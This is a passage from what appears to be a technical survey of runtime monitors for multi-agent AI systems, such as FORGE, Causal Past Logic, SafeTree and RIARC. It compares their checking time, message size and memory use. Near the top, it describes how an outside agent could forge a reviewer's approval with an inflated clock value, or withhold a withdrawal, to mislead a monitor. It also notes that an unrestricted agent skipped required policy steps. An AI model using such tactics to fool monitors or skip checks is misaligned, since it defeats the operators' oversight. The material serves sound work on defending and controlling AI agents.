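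The other firm could also sign a log of those calls. A valid signature would show that the firm's key signed the log and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the log is complete. If each entry contained a hash of the one before, the company could detect an entry deleted after the firm had handed over a later hash, but not a call that the firm never logged. The company can confirm only events that also left a record in its own systems. If the writer's log contains an approval from the company's reviewer, for example, the reviewer's own log can confirm it. The company has no such record for a read from the other firm's database or for a helper that the writer created there.

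Relying on an outside agent's reports can also corrupt the monitor's information about the company's own agents. In Causal Past Logic, an outside writer could attach a forged approval from the reviewer with a clock value of 1,000. The sender would accept it as the newest information and then ignore the reviewer's real updates, because their clock values are lower. Bollig's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes every agent runs the algorithm correctly. If each agent signed the information about itself, the writer could no longer forge an approval, but it could still withhold a newer message that withdrew one.

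For some actions, the company can avoid relying on the account by keeping the tool on its own side. For example, the outside sender might have to use the company's email gateway to write to the supplier. Macaroons, credentials that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, suit this arrangement. A holder can add conditions to a macaroon but not remove them, and a condition can require proof from a third party. The company could give the writer a macaroon that works only with the reviewer's proof for the exact text. The other firm could still send the findings from its own email system, so the company would also need the first gate, on the message that carries the findings to the writer.

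## What checking costs in time and message size

In the published tests, checking one action usually took about a millisecond or less. Refusing an action caused a much longer delay, because the agent had to call its model again before it could continue.

### The time for one check

| System | Time added | Test | Left out of the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTree | 0.22 to 1.12 ms per request | two small applications, about five services per request | blocking a request |
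| Causal Past Logic | 0.05 to 0.07 ms per event | code-review guard, four agents | encoding, sending and storing the data |
| FORGE | 0.19 ms per decision in the monitor, 0.72 ms as seen by the agent's program | 32 customer service agents at once | new model calls after a refusal |

Grewal and colleagues ran SafeTree on one computer with an i7 processor and 16 GB of memory, and sent requests slowly enough to avoid queues. Bollig timed only the monitor's own updates, on an Intel Core i9-9880H. The FORGE figures from Palumbo and colleagues are medians over eight airline tasks from τ²-Bench. The 0.19 ms figure includes any wait for the engine's copy of the graph to catch up, and the 0.72 ms figure adds the trip between the agent's program and the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues report that the combined checks in their simulations took on the order of microseconds per event.

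τ²-Bench tasks took about 53 to 82 seconds to complete on average, depending on the model and the domain. In a task of that length, 100 checks at 0.72 ms each would take 72 ms, or about 0.1% of the time. If newer models finished the same tasks ten times faster, the checks would take about 1% of the time.

### What a refusal costs

The whole-task times from Palumbo and colleagues show a larger effect:

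| Test | Mean time without FORGE | With FORGE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | 63.8 s | 63.6 s | 0% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | +5% |
| MALADE | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | +13% |
| AgentDojo, provenance policy | 5.9 s | 7.7 s | +30% |
| AgentDojo, FIDES policy | 5.9 s | 10.2 s | +72% |
| Leak test, rule for classified data | 5.3 s | 7.6 to 7.9 s | +43% to +49% |
| Leak test, rule about influence | 5.3 s | 11.1 s | +109% |

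The paper's summary gives somewhat different increases for three of these tests: under 7% for τ²-Bench, about 20% for MALADE and 35% to 104% for the leak test.

Retries explain much of the difference between the rows. In MALADE, FORGE refused 40 lookups over 15 trials, and trials took 7.9 seconds longer on average. That comes to about 3 seconds per refusal, roughly 4,000 times as long as a decision. The retries also raised the average cost of a trial from $0.059 to $0.071.

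AgentDojo shows the same pattern. With the provenance policy, the mean time rose by 30% but the median by only about 6%, so a minority of runs must have become much slower. About a third of the runs contained a refusal. With the stricter FIDES policy, 58% of runs contained a refusal, and the mean time rose by 72%. A company that wants faster agents would therefore gain more from preventing unnecessary refusals than from speeding up the policy engine.

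Agent-C added more time in absolute terms. On a server with four H100 graphics processors, Kamath and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds for the unrestricted agent. The 480 seconds include running the Z3 solver, generating text that was then discarded, and taking any extra steps the policy requires, so the figure doesn't show how long Z3 alone took. The unrestricted agent followed the policy in little more than a third of runs, and may have been faster partly because it skipped steps such as identifying the customer.

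A second language model that judges the agent's actions can use more computing resources than a formal check. DynaGuard, one such system, took 494 seconds per task in the same comparison. It raised peak graphics memory from 68 GB to 81 GB, while Agent-C raised it to 70 GB.

The way an agent retries also affects how many tokens it uses. With Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, Agent-C used an average of 415 output tokens per call to the agent when it deleted a bad tool call and continued from the tool's name. When it prompted the model again instead, it used 899 output tokens, and input tokens rose from 3,885 to 6,522. With commercial models, Agent-C has to prompt the model again.

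### What makes a check slower

SafeTree's overhead depends mainly on the number of calls. Grewal and colleagues generated artificial applications whose requests produced trees of 3 to 1,365 services. The added time grew linearly, by about 0.08 ms per service on average. At that rate, checking the largest tree would add about 112 ms. Checking a more typical tree of about 31 services added at most 2 ms.

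The header doesn't grow with the tree, and the largest policy tested, with 38 states, needed only six bits. Running four policies at once took 0.68 ms, compared with 0.28 ms for one.

With Causal Past Logic, messages get longer as the guard and the number of agents grow. Bollig varied the number of agents, the number of conditions joined by "and" in the guard, and the number of variables that the guard reads:

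| Agents | Conditions | Variables | Time to process a received message | Data added to each message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 ms | 1.9 KB |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.76 ms | 14.1 KB |
| 8 | 128 | 1 | 1.45 ms | 27.3 KB |
| 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.90 ms | 58.0 KB |

Other monitors become slower as the history gets longer. Agent-C's formula contains every tool call so far, although Z3 can reuse some of its earlier work. FORGE's graph grows throughout a session. For a rule with a time window, such as ALBERT's deadlines, checking time depends on how many events fall inside the window. The containment rule takes longer to check on a larger network, because the shield has to copy its model of the world and search for paths.

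Waiting can take longer than any of this. A merge may have to wait for the slowest test, and a person could take hours to approve an email. Faster monitoring would not shorten either delay.

### Messages among 256 agents

Vaid's networks had 256 agents, eight times as many as Bollig's largest test. If the data grew linearly, each message would carry about 136 KB:

```
growth from 2 to 32 agents:   (17.0 − 1.1) / 30  =  0.53 KB per agent
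extrapolated to 256 agents:   17.0 + 224 × 0.53  =  about 136 KB
```

Each of Vaid's agents read the code of six neighbours per round. If each reading counted as a message, one round with the same guard would have 1,536 messages and about 209 MB of monitoring data. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement.

The data travels separately from the message's text, so it uses no model tokens. Sending 136 KB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about a millisecond. The volume would matter more to a company that stores every message for an audit.

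Most of the 209 MB per round is unnecessary, because the guard in the test refers to only one agent but the messages carry entries for all of them. Bollig notes that an earlier method kept clock entries only for the processes named in a formula, and that the same saving is possible here. The values stored for the other agents could also be dropped, since no guard reads them. Each message would then need only one entry of about 0.53 KB, and the total would fall to less than 1 MB per round.

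This saving disappears for a rule that covers every agent, such as "no agent has read customer data", because the formula then has a part for each agent. With 256 agents, a message would carry about 512 truth values for each agent, or 131,000 in all. At about 13 bytes each, as in one of Bollig's larger tests, they would total about 1.7 MB. Storing each value as a single bit instead of as text would reduce this to about 16 KB.

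### Half a million processes

Aceto and colleagues tested RIARC with far more processes than any of the agent systems had. In their largest test, a program created 500,000 Erlang processes and produced about 200 million events on a computer with a Core i9-9880H and 16 GB of memory. Another test had the same number of events but only 5,000 processes, which ran for longer. The table compares each with the same program without monitoring, at the highest load:

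| Processes | Response time | Memory | Processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | +95% to +97% | +23% to +56% | +123% |
| 5,000 | +190% to +194% | +8% to +10% | +50% to +52% |

The percentages are large partly because the processes did little except answer messages. With 5,000 processes under a steady load, the response time with RIARC was 98 ms, which implies about 33 ms without it. The extra 65 ms would add little to the response time of an agent that waits seconds for a model.

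Collecting the events and delivering them in the right order took longer than checking them. Aceto and colleagues estimated that the check took about 5 microseconds per event.

In the tests, one central monitor ran out of memory at about 70,000 to 80,000 processes, on an older computer with 8 GB of memory, because events arrived faster than it could handle them. This is weak evidence against using a central monitor for language-model agents, which act much more slowly. A full run of the test produced about 40 million events, which 1,000 agents would take more than 11 hours to produce at one event per second each. If each check took 5 microseconds, checking these agents would keep a central monitor busy 0.5% of the time. Rules that search a long history would take longer per event.

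### What a monitor can forget

In a run that lasts for days, memory can become a bigger problem than time. How much of the history a monitor can delete without changing a verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the monitor must keep |
|---|---|
| No agent has read customer data since a person approved | one bit |
| A person approved an email to this recipient in the last 30 minutes | approvals from the last 30 minutes |
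| No agent uses the same approval code twice | every code used so far |
| No email that customer data has influenced | a label on everything that could influence a later action |
| No email that customer data has influenced, unless a reviewer approved after the read | reads whose approval has not yet reached everything they influenced |

In Causal Past Logic, each agent stores only the latest information about the others, so it discards most events. The clock counters keep getting longer, but slowly, reaching seven digits after a million events.

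FORGE keeps the whole graph for the session. The number of edges can grow faster than the number of events, because each model response gets an edge from every message in the agent's history. A conversation with 1,000 tool calls would have about a million such edges. Nearly all of them are redundant for a rule about chains, because each response already depends on the one before it.

For the rule about emails and customer data, a monitor could delete old events as well as edges, because whether a new event gets the label depends only on the events directly before it. The monitor needs to keep labels only for running agents, undelivered messages and stored files. In the payment run, it could delete the record of verifier 2's database query once the label had passed to the summary. RIARC deletes an agent's monitor when the agent finishes, but doing that for verifier 2 would be unsafe because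 the record of the query might be lost too.

To enforce a rule that requires approval after each read, the monitor has to record which read each approval covered. Suppose the writer receives customer data directly from the reader, and a reviewer's approval of the same data arrives by another route. If the monitor used only a single "contains unapproved data" label, the data that came directly would still carry it, and the monitor might refuse an email that the policy allows. The monitor can delete its record of a read only when the approval has reached every running agent, undelivered message and stored file that the read influenced. Any later email influenced by the read will then also come after the approval. This assumes that an agent's next action depends on everything it has received.

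If the company changes its rules during a run, a new rule might concern events that the monitor has already deleted. An auditor also can't tell from a label alone where the data came from. The company could keep the complete record on disk and only the labels in memory.

Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding incremental evaluation to FORGE. The engine would update its earlier conclusions when an event arrives instead of deriving them again. This would save time in long sessions, but it would not by itself reduce the size of the graph.

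### Large groups created during a run

None of these tests timed a policy that connects a large group of agents created during a run. FORGE's 32 agents served separate customers, so no decision had to search a graph that all of them had built. In another test, FORGE's monitor handled about 24,000 decisions per second, but the recorded requests came from 128 sessions with about eight requests each. That test also used finished graphs, so the timing didn't include updating them.

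RIARC's tests had enough processes, which the program created as it ran. But each monitor checked the message numbers of its own process, so none had to connect a read by one process with an action by another. Bollig's largest test had 32 agents, all known in advance, and SafeTree's largest trees contained only nested calls.

The payment run would make a suitable test. The reviewer could create 10, 100 and then 1,000 verifiers, each of which reads customer data and returns a summary. Researchers could then measure how long the monitor takes to decide on the main agent's email and how much memory it uses.

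Measurements of checking time should also include the slowest decisions, because the main agent has to wait for every verifier. Suppose one check in 100 is slow and each of 100 verifiers runs one check. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least one verifier is slow is about 63%, even though the median check is fast.
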